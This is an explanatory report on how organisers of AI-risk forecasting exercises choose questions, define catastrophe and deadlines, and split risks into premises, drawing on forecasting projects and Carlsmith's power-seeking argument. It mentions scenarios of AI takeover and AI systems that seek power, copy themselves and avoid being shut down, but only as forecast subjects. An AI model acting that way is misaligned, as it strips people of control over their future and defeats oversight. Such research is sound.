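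That figure can be compared with the value of the best possible question, one whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen. The value of that question is the entropy of her forecast, a measure of her uncertainty. For a forecast of p, the entropy is −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p). At 25% this comes to 0.811 bits, so the question in the example is worth about 5% of the maximum. This was a good question by the project's standards. When Rosenberg and colleagues found the most valuable question for each concerned participant, the median value was 5.29% of the maximum.

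*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same quantity as the expected fall in entropy. By that measure, the answer to the question in the example would remove about 5% of the participant's uncertainty.

Questions score higher under this method when they concern events that are both reasonably likely and likely to change minds, so questions about rare warning signs score very low. The skeptics' median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so for the median skeptic the question scored 0.01% of the maximum. A funder who wants early warnings would still want that question included, and Rosenberg and colleagues discuss such events separately as "red flags".

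An organiser also has to choose between ranking questions by bits and ranking them by share of the maximum. For example, a skeptic might put the risk at 1%, and expect to move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. A question about that event gives her about 0.0075 bits, less than a fifth of what the concerned participant gets from the counterpart question. But that is over 9% of her maximum, compared with 5% for the concerned participant. Someone who starts near zero has little uncertainty to remove, so an organiser who averages bits across a mixed group will mostly pick the questions that matter to people who are already worried. In the project, the concerned group's best question for 2030 gave 40 times as many bits as the skeptics' best question, but only about twice as large a share of the maximum.

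For the median participant in each group, six of the questions scored zero on both measures. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. A funder who chose questions by how often their subjects were in the news might well have picked these two. But participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these forecasts, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that some questions scored zero because they were poorly worded, not because their subjects were unimportant.

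### Questions drawn from interviews with experts

McCaslin and colleagues used the same measure to test whether their interviews produced better questions than forecasting platforms do. Their larger question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each of the 24 interviews lasted about an hour, and the events an interviewee named had to be at least 10% likely. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

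Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions from the interviews, spending about a minute on each. They later spent about twenty minutes per question on most of a shorter list. This produced careful ratings for 13 interview questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.10).

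This is encouraging evidence for interviews, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The top-rated question for 2030 concerned AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum, mainly because one superforecaster rated it at 25%, while the other seven ratings averaged about 0.5%. That superforecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Going by the published averages, leaving out that rating would reduce the overall advantage of the interview questions by roughly a third.

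The comparison also favoured the interview questions because the same eight superforecasters had helped to screen them, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly by popularity. Platform users pick questions that interest them, and the platforms were not looking for questions with high value of information. Part of the ninefold advantage may therefore come simply from screening, and a funder could get some of that advantage by asking forecasters to rate existing questions.

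All eight raters thought that extinction from AI had less than a 1% chance. McCaslin and colleagues asked concerned experts to rate only two of the ten platform questions, and the experts thought highly of one, which asked whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040. They rated it at 4.19% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.14% from the superforecasters. There is no figure for how the experts would compare the two sources of questions, but platform questions might do much better with them.

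The platform questions were also more often about how fast AI was advancing, and less often about what might go wrong, than the interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues labelled the 75 interview questions and 265 platform questions by topic. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, featured in 35% of the interview questions and 18% of the platform questions. Concrete harms from AI featured in 33% and 10%. Because a question could have several labels, they also calculated each topic's share of all the labels, and the pattern was the same: alignment made up 20% of the interview labels and 12% of the platform labels, and harms made up 20% and 7%.

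These shares don't show what experts in general want to know, because they depend on who was interviewed and how. The researchers found their experts through recommendations from their funders and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. In the interviews, experts usually named a worrying sign, then a later and more worrying one, and so on. Interviewers switched to reassuring signs only occasionally, for example when someone's starting estimate was already extremely high. If they had routinely asked for reassuring signs, fewer of the 75 questions would probably have been about harms.

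### What each camp wants to know

The skeptical superforecasters and a group of 11 concerned experts both rated questions from the interviews. The table gives the average value of five questions as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Skeptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or travel by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will be feasible and cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
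| AI systems independently buy over $1 million of goods or services a year by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No highly capable AI system shows good signs of alignment by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Both groups rated the first question highest among those due by 2030, but they had nearly opposite opinions of the other four. A concerned expert would learn a lot from finding out whether alignment had succeeded by 2070, while a typical superforecaster would learn almost nothing. The ratings are too few to rank the questions reliably, since only four to six experts rated each one and no difference between the questions' average ratings was statistically significant within either group.

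Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern with different questions, which makes it less likely that chance explains all of it. The skeptics' most valuable questions for 2030 were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, while the concerned group's were about alignment research and dangerous abilities. Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. News that the alignment researchers had done so would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate.

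The people who nominate questions therefore influence what the final list can show. Concerned experts might nominate twenty questions about alignment, none of which could do much to persuade a skeptic that the danger had grown, while skeptics might track lethal technologies and AI accidents closely but miss the research results that would reassure the concerned group. In both cases the forecasters could answer every question honestly and accurately, and the other camp would still have good reason to find the exercise unhelpful.

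### Paid series on platforms and IARPA's contest

Funders who pay for a series on a public platform usually leave most of the question writing to its staff. A Metaculus client therefore has the most influence at the start, when it describes the problem that the staff will turn into questions. The policy research organisation RAND also puts policy questions to an open crowd through its Forecasting Initiative, and it matters there too who chose the questions.

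Platform staff want questions that make a good contest. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) contains instructions for an AI model that screens possible questions, written in the voice of a Metaculus administrator preparing a tournament. Under these instructions, a good question is hard enough that further research should change the forecast, has a very uncertain outcome ("high entropy"), and carries little risk that the relevant information will come out only after the resolution date.

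These criteria suit tests of forecasting skill, because a question with an obvious answer doesn't separate good forecasters from bad ones. They are less suitable for a series on catastrophe. An event with a 50% chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a 1% chance has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so strict screening for uncertainty would remove most questions about rare warning signs. A funder that wants those questions included has to say so when it explains its goals.

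Popular questions may not be the most useful as indicators. McCaslin and colleagues looked at the five most popular questions on Metaculus on 25 July 2024, which included who would win the American presidential election and what the population of digital people would be five years after AGI. They thought only one of the five, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, was interesting mainly as a sign of something more important. They also suspected that their own questions would attract fewer forecasters because they were more technical. A paid series can use prizes to draw people to questions they would otherwise skip. It may not need many forecasters, since Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on the 2019 questions, which drew 25 to 100 people each.

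IARPA wrote the questions for its own forecasting contest. It wanted to find out which research team had the best methods, which is probably why it gave every team the same list. If the teams had chosen their own questions, one could have improved its score by choosing easy ones. A funder that writes one list for all competitors prevents this, and can also choose questions about the events it cares about.

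Forecasters who have answered different questions are hard to compare. Prieto scored Metaculus forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value in the range as equally likely gets zero. Users averaged 0.701 on Open Philanthropy's questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's numerical questions. He could not tell whether these questions were harder or people had put in less effort. In an earlier series on AI, run in late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on numerical questions. They may have scored higher than users did on Open Philanthropy's questions because they were better forecasters or because their questions were easier.

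The 2019 commission's questions ran at the same time on Metaculus and Hypermind, another forecasting platform. Comparing the two sets of forecasts could help to separate these explanations, because it would show how much the answers to the same questions depended on the crowd. Prieto, however, analysed only the Metaculus forecasts.

IARPA's reason for writing the questions applies less well to most forecasts of AI risk. In a contest between teams, an odd choice of questions affects every team, so the agency can still learn which methods work best. When one organiser produces a single median for the press, there are no competing teams to compare, and an odd choice of questions directly affects the reported figure.

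### Ways to limit the effect of the choice

The easiest precaution is to report results by category as well as in total. The pooled result for the 2019 set hid two important errors, which Prieto found by sorting the existing questions into categories. An organiser can go further by fixing the categories and the number of questions in each before anyone forecasts. Readers who think paper counts are a poor measure of progress can then ignore those results, and they'll know the organiser didn't add or drop a category to suit the answers.

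Inviting nominations from opposed camps deals with the problem at an earlier stage. An organiser could let each camp fill half the list, with a few questions that both sides value. The disagreement project came close to this, since both groups suggested questions, but staff made the selection. Giving the camps the final say would reduce the power of the organiser and the funder, although it would probably produce some questions that are hard to resolve. Experts may also lose interest after suggesting questions, which is the enjoyable part. McCaslin and colleagues found them willing to do this but much less willing to rate the questions.

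Someone still has to decide how to divide people into camps. Dividing them by their views on extinction leaves out those who worry more about surveillance or lost jobs, and those who think the greater danger is adopting AI too slowly. A funder that cares about one of these subjects should add a third group of nominators, because the existing two groups have little reason to raise it.

Funders are unlikely to bring AI risk skeptics and concerned forecasters to agreement by 2030 just by choosing better questions. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each question could be expected to narrow the gap between a skeptic's forecast and a concerned participant's. The best question they found was whether an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected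 to narrow a typical pair's gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A public list of rejected questions would let outsiders check the selection. McCaslin et al. published all 75 of their rejected questions, including a few they never finished writing. To save the experts' time, they had asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to predict which questions the experts would find valuable. These predictions were a poor guide. As a check, the researchers had also kept a random question from the bottom half of the list, about AI systems buying goods and services, and the experts rated it second among the questions due by 2030. The team may have rejected other good questions, and because the list is public, other people can look for them.

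Publishing the list takes very little work once the questions are written, though a client with confidential plans might object. Even a full list would leave out subjects that nobody thought to propose.

Ranking questions by value of information gives an organiser a stated reason for each choice, which is better than picking whatever seems interesting. But the ranking depends on forecasts that people find difficult. In the interview study, the superforecasters had to revise many of their first answers because they were inconsistent. Their average estimate of extinction risk also rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a survey the following year, because two of them had changed their minds. A question's value depends on that starting estimate, so the ranking can change even when the questions stay the same.

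Dai and colleagues use market prices instead of asking people for these judgments. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and asked eight AI models to propose a related question for each that would be answered within a particular 30-day window. They then compared the original bet's average price in the 24 hours before the answer to the related question emerged with its average in the 24 hours after. A large change suggests that the answer mattered to people with money at stake. For any one question, the change doesn't show how far the price would have moved with the opposite answer, but the average over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the value of information.

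Even the best models in the test narrowly beat a baseline that picked times at random. More capable models scored higher, so newer ones may do better, and cheap, good questions would help funders who can't afford two dozen interviews. But the method needs an active market in the larger question. Dai and colleagues could use events that had already resolved, whereas a bet on human extinction by 2100 would tie up money for decades and could not be paid out if extinction happened.

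All of these rankings also depend on the larger question the organiser chooses. The median participants in the disagreement project judged American economic growth worthless as a guide to existential catastrophe, but a finance ministry that wanted to know how AI would affect tax revenue might rank it first. Even changing the larger question from extinction to the deaths of a tenth of humanity could rearrange the list, because a skeptic who thinks extinction nearly impossible may still think a very large disaster possible, and would want to know about different warning signs.

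## Defining the event and the deadline

Forecasters can't estimate "AI risk" until someone chooses an event and a deadline. The event could be the death of every human being, the death of most of them, or a world in which people survive but AI systems hold the power. The deadline could be 2030, 2100 or the year 3000. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 22 forecasters, some skeptical and some concerned about AI risk, about several of these combinations. The concerned group's median was about 170 times the skeptics' median for one combination, but only 1.3 times as high for another.

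### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then look together for evidence that would change their minds. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The funder had recommended some of them, and the organisers expected all eleven to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

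The project lasted eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for short-range questions that might settle the argument. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when the tone became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

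Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups understood each other's arguments well. The groups also agreed about how far AI would advance. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Yet their forecasts of existential catastrophe hardly converged. At the end, the skeptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The gap between the groups' median forecasts of catastrophe is a poor guide to how much forecasters in general disagree, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed.

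### What each definition includes

The project's main question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which covered only extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if world output was below $1 trillion a year, or the population was below 1 million, for at least a million years. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, so it wouldn't count if the survivors eventually rebuilt a modest economy.

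That disaster would count under a second question, which asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The answer doesn't depend on whether anyone survives or whether humanity later recovers.

A third set of questions, in a survey on long-term outcomes, covered a wider range of harms. These included extinction caused by AI, deliberately or accidentally, or by people misusing it; a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level; and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The organisers worded the outcomes so that no two could both happen, which let them add the probabilities.

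| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Each pair of medians would support a different headline. With the first pair, a newspaper could report that worried experts see a one in five chance of AI ending civilisation, while skilled forecasters see about one in 800. With the second, it could report that the experts see nearly a one in three chance of AI killing most of humanity, and that even the skeptics put the chance at one in a hundred. With the last, it could report that both camps agree there is at least a 30% chance of AI doing severe harm. Rosenberg and colleagues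 put the first and last pairs in their abstract, so its readers see both the disagreement and the agreement.

Changing the event from existential catastrophe to mass death raised the skeptics' median about eightfold but the concerned group's by only about 60%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that skeptics may doubt that an AI could easily kill people in remote places, or may expect society to respond before the damage became total. Either view would lower a forecast of extinction much more than a forecast of 60% of people dying.

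The near-agreement on the wider set needs some caution. That set combines outcomes in which everybody dies with outcomes in which people live on unhappily, and the skeptics were relatively worried about the unhappy ones. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause the large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%. The groups' views also overlapped less than the medians suggest, since at least three quarters of the concerned participants put the thousand-year risk higher than the median skeptic did. Some narrowing was likely in any case, because the organisers had selected people for their views on extinction and existential catastrophe, and the groups would probably differ most on those questions.

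### How the deadline changes the gap

With the wider set of outcomes, the participants' forecasts for separate periods show how much the choice of 2100 matters.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

In the concerned group's column, 90% of the total probability of harm falls before 2100, compared with 19% in the skeptics' column. Spread evenly over the years, the skeptics' figures come to about 0.10 percentage points a year until 2100 and 0.12 a year in the following century. A funder that asks only about the period before 2100 therefore leaves out most of the harm the skeptics expect, and may conclude that they think AI is safe.

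The columns add up to 39% and 39.6%, so the two groups' totals are almost the same. But when asked about the whole thousand years, the median skeptic gave a 70% chance of none of these outcomes, leaving 30% for the bad ones. Both calculations are correct, because the medians of separate questions need not add up to the median of the total. An organiser could report a gap of ten points or no gap from the same survey.

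The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". One skeptic said their view of extinction risk would be very different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. This skeptic expected AI as capable as people to arrive later than the concerned group did, then to take time to go wrong, and then to take a long time to kill everyone.

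Long deadlines are also a problem because nobody has shown that people can forecast so far ahead. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts still beat simple historical rates over 25 years on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than over the shorter period. The thousand-year forecasts are useful for understanding where the groups disagree, but they deserve very little weight as estimates of what will happen by 3023.

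### How the organisers chose existential catastrophe

The organisers initially wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, in which an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This would include a permanent dystopia with billions of people alive. After several interviews with experts, they still had no satisfactory resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia, and they found lost potential even harder to define. They asked advisers from the concerned side about limiting the definition to extinction and unrecoverable collapse. The advisers thought this covered enough of what mattered, so the organisers used that definition.

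Consulting the concerned side made sense, because too narrow a definition would mainly leave out risks that side worried about. But the advisers could represent only their own view of the danger. One reader who commented on the online summary by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave probabilities similar to the concerned group's for very bad outcomes, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. This reader found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading.

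In a longer exchange with the organisers, the same reader estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI takeover. They expected the economy to grow enormously when AI systems took control, and saw no reason for it to collapse. In one of their scenarios, AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but leave a large surviving population with a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything. In a third, AI systems kill all but a few hundred thousand people and later help the survivors' descendants recover. None of these scenarios would meet the million-year test, although people would have permanently lost control of their future in all of them.

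Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems will take control against people's wishes, and that a quarter of those takeovers would end in extinction or permanent collapse. The forecaster's answer to the project's question should then be 10%, and readers who take "existential catastrophe" in Ord's sense will greatly underestimate how worried the forecaster is.

The organisers replied that the 60% question had served as a check on the main one. The skeptics thought mass death much more likely than existential catastrophe, but the gap between the groups was still very large. A small amount of extra data suggested that using the less extreme outcome would not greatly change which short-range questions were most informative. The organisers also pointed to the survey on long-term outcomes and said they would look for better definitions of takeover in future projects.

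This only partly answers the objection. The 60% question covers a takeover that kills most people, but not one that kills few or none. If AI systems controlled everything but treated people tolerably well, the survey's questions about death or unhappiness wouldn't cover that outcome either. The reply gives good reason to think the camps would still disagree about mass death, whatever the threshold. But it doesn't show how far apart they are on takeover, which could be the outcome that matters most to some of the concerned group.

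The closest question was about AI displacing humans, which the organisers had added partly because participants and early readers wanted to discuss takeover. Its definition covered any future in which AI had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. That would include people happily following the advice of AI systems acting in their interests, and it was unclear whether people gradually merging with AI would count. The organisers accepted these criticisms, and Rosenberg and colleagues listed a better definition of takeover as a task for later research.

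### Events people can judge and events they care about

A question about AI takeover is hard to write because someone has to be able to say whether a takeover has happened, and power is harder to measure than population or economic output. Refining the definition brings the question closer to what people fear but also creates more disputed cases for a judge to decide. For example, one reader suggested counting a takeover if the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans whenever they wanted to, then agreed that this needed another condition, because people might have deliberately chosen trustworthy AI systems as their successors.

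The project's own definition is precise but almost impossible to check. If the population fell to 900,000 in 2090, nobody could confirm an unrecoverable collapse for another million years. In cases like this, precise criteria mainly help forecasters picture the same event.

The definition also had rules about causes and about who counts as human, and the organisers gave the funder's staff a role in applying them. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. Half the panel would work on global health and well-being, and half on reducing long-run risks to humanity. If people chose to become digital beings, that would not count as a catastrophe, even if no biological humans remained. A panel of the funder's researchers would decide whether unclear cases met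 this exception.

This panel will almost certainly never meet, because its members would not survive an extinction to rule on it. The organisers probably intended it to make "caused by AI" more definite. Splitting it between the funder's two areas of work was a sensible precaution, but an outside panel would have worked just as well, and participants would not have had to imagine how the people funding the exercise would rule.

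The causal rule matters more than the choice of judges, because it covers disasters in which AI is only one of several causes. One skeptic noted that it would probably include a virus that terrorists designed with AI, or a nuclear war that began because AI had shifted the balance of power. The skeptic thought AI would be so widespread by 2100 that it would probably play a major part in almost any disaster on that scale except an asteroid strike. They gave a 1.5% chance of AI causing the deaths of 60% of humanity, and said this was higher than their earlier forecasts of catastrophe would have suggested. Readers who take "caused by AI" to mean only an AI system attacking people would misunderstand the 1.5% figure.

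Organisers have more freedom in defining long-range events than they may realise. When money or a public record is at stake, a judge must be able to tell whether the event happened, but nobody will settle a forecast for 2100 in time to reward most of the people who made it. When an organiser scores forecasters against one another's answers, as the institute did for long-range questions in 2022, the forecasters need a shared understanding of the event more than a measurable threshold. An organiser could therefore ask about takeover in plain language, give a few examples of what would and wouldn't count, and tell readers that this definition was looser than the others.

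### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament used simpler thresholds. It defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity in a year would count as a catastrophe, and so would one that left 6,000 survivors. A slower disaster might meet neither threshold. If AI killed 8% of the remaining population in every five-year period for forty years, nearly half of humanity would be dead (ignoring births), but the deaths would not count as a catastrophe.

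Rosenberg and colleagues confirm that the AI specialists' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, as the unofficial summary reported. The specialists' median for extinction was 3%, so a funder quoting them could make the danger look four times as large by choosing the catastrophe figure. Among superforecasters, the catastrophe median was nearly six times the extinction median.

The superforecasters' medians for 2030 and 2100 show how the event and the deadline work together.

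| Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | 2.13% | 213 times |
| Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.38% | 3,800 times |

Superforecasters thought catastrophe 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but less than six times as likely by 2100. The same people gave all four answers about the same technology, yet their estimates ranged from 0.0001% (one in a million) to 2.13%. The smallest figure should probably be read as "almost impossible", since few people have practice in telling one in a million from one in ten million. Without it, the estimates still range from 0.01% to 2.13%.

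The choice of event can change which risk ranks higher. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI, but thought AI several times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A foundation dividing money between the two would have reason to favour nuclear weapons if it had asked about catastrophe, and AI if it had asked about extinction. It should decide which outcome it wants to prevent before commissioning the forecast.

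### Finding a mismatch and asking for several forecasts

Forecasters' written reasons often show that they had a different event in mind from the one in the question. In the 2023 project, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts of existential catastrophe. One of them had moved some of the probability to AI takeover, which the question did not count, so the lower forecast does not show that this person had become less worried about AI in general. Only the written reasons distinguish this case from one where good news lowered the forecast, because the numbers look the same.

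Another sign is that several of the skeptics gave low numbers but expressed serious concern. One called a 1% risk high, and another disliked the name "risk-concerned" for the other camp because they considered themselves concerned too. The second also thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Someone who saw only the group's 0.12% forecast might conclude that these people wanted nothing done.

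Before the exercise starts, a funder could ask half a dozen likely participants to each write a paragraph describing the AI disaster that worries them most, then check whether the draft resolution criteria would count each one. If three of them describe a takeover with few deaths and the question is about extinction, the funder would need to change the criteria or add another question.

The best remedy is to ask one panel about several events (such as extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity and takeover) by several dates (such as 2030, 2050 and 2100). Differences between the answers then can't come from differences between the people. In the 2023 project, much of the most useful evidence about definitions came from the survey on long-term outcomes, which the organisers added because a participant suggested it. It would have been better to plan that survey from the start and to ask every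 question at the same stage, since forecasts can change over eight weeks.

Asking for several forecasts also exposes careless answers. Extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it, and an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled that some forecasters had given earlier dates higher probabilities than later ones. An organiser who asks only about 2100 wouldn't see this mistake and might include the careless forecasters in the median.

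Nine questions take longer to answer than one, and tired participants may start copying their first answer with small adjustments. An organiser could reduce the burden by asking for full written reasons on only two or three. It should also name the headline forecast before anyone answers and publish the other eight beside it, so that neither the organiser nor the funder can choose the most striking number afterwards.

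## Splitting a risk into premises and adding conditions

A forecaster who answers one broad question about AI catastrophe must first judge several things, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and whether people will be able to control it. An organiser can instead ask about each of these separately and combine the answers, or ask forecasters to assume one step and estimate only what would follow. Both methods make a forecast easier to examine, but they can also change the published number severalfold even if no forecaster's opinion changes.

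Forecasters use the word decomposition for splitting a risk into steps that must all happen. For three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A) × P(C, if A and B)

Every probability after the first is a conditional forecast, because it assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company builds a certain AI system, a 40% chance that it loses control of the system if it builds it, and a 10% chance that the loss of control kills people. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%.

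### Carlsmith's six premises

Good Judgment's superforecasters worked through a chain of this kind when they reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy. In September 2022, 21 of them, including ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered alone. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023.

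The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining or losing power would lead to. In the table, each premise's probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and each running product is the chance that every premise so far is true. The superforecasters' figures are their medians from May 2023.

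| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
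| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises imply a 42% chance that all three are true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If the survey had ended there, Good Judgment could have reported that superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith, whose work they were checking. The order reverses at the fourth premise, and the fifth accounts for the largest part of the final gap, since Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the superforecasters' 5%.

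Decomposition is useful mainly because it shows where forecasters disagree, which the totals alone do not. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that such powerful AI would arrive and that it would be hard to control. Their total was lower because they expected people to contain the damage.

### The last premise

The sixth premise differs from the others because no event could settle it. Two people could agree on exactly what happens after AI systems take power and still disagree about whether the result is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith wrote that this premise was substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, which made him less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. He has a good case, since accurate forecasts about elections and wars aren't evidence of good judgment about what would make the future worthless.

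A median can badly misrepresent a disagreement about values. In September 2022, nine of the 21 superforecasters gave this premise 95% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less. The median was 76.5%, which was close to almost none of their answers. By May 2023, the median had fallen to 40%.

Replacing the superforecasters' median of 40% for the sixth premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. An organiser could avoid this sensitivity by stopping at the fifth premise, publishing the chance that humanity permanently loses power, and letting readers decide how bad that would be.

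Even the empirical premises had no strict resolution criteria. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form that earlier reviewers of the report filled in, Open Philanthropy warned that some of the claims were "imprecisely operationalized" and asked only for a loose sense of the reviewers' views. That was reasonable for a discussion among colleagues, but the superforecasters filled in nearly the same form, and their answers became a published forecast. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because of the term "strategic awareness", which is part of the definition of an APS system.

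Carlsmith disclosed his job at the funder and his small edits to the spreadsheet, so readers know that the funder's analyst decided how to divide the argument into premises. The disclosure doesn't show what the superforecasters would have said if he had divided it differently.

### One review, several totals

The superforecasters' probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, but Good Judgment published a figure of 1% for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The same project also produced a figure of 6%.

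The first gap arises because the product of the median premise probabilities can differ from the median of the forecasters' totals. Suppose three forecasters consider an argument with two premises. Ann gives them 80% and 20%, Ben gives 20% and 80%, and Cara gives 20% to both. Multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities gives totals of 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median total is 16%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and 20% × 20% is 4%. If Cara instead gives 80% to both premises, her total becomes 64% and the median total is still 16%, but the premise medians now multiply to 64%.

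The error can therefore go in either direction, as it did in the review. In September 2022 the medians of the six premises multiplied to about 0.9%, while the median of the individual totals was 0.3%. In May 2023 the medians multiplied to 0.2%, while the median of the individual totals was 1%. In either round, a funder could have quoted the higher or the lower figure as the superforecasters' view. The median of the individual totals is the better choice, because it is either at least one forecaster's own estimate or the midpoint between two forecasters' estimates.

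The 6% came from a different question. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, then estimate the chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed because it had lost control of AGI. This question extended the deadline by 130 years, dropped the $1 trillion of damage and the other intermediate steps, and removed any doubt about whether AGI would arrive by 2070.

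Doubt about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 is the easiest of these to put back. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then. Multiplying the 6% by 40% gives about 2.4% for the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200, although this is again a product of medians. Conversely, dividing the 1% total by 80%, the median chance of APS systems by 2070, gives about 1.25% for the risk if those systems arrive by then.

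That leaves 1.25% and 6%, which both assume that very powerful AI arrives by 2070. AGI and APS systems are defined differently, though Carlsmith himself wondered whether the difference justified a gap as large as the one between 40% and 80%. The later deadline, the broader description of the disaster and the absence of intermediate steps could each explain part of the remaining gap, but they all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. An organiser could measure the effect of the intermediate steps by randomly splitting a group in half and asking both halves about the same event and deadline, one half through the chain of steps and the other in a single question.

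### The multiple stage fallacy

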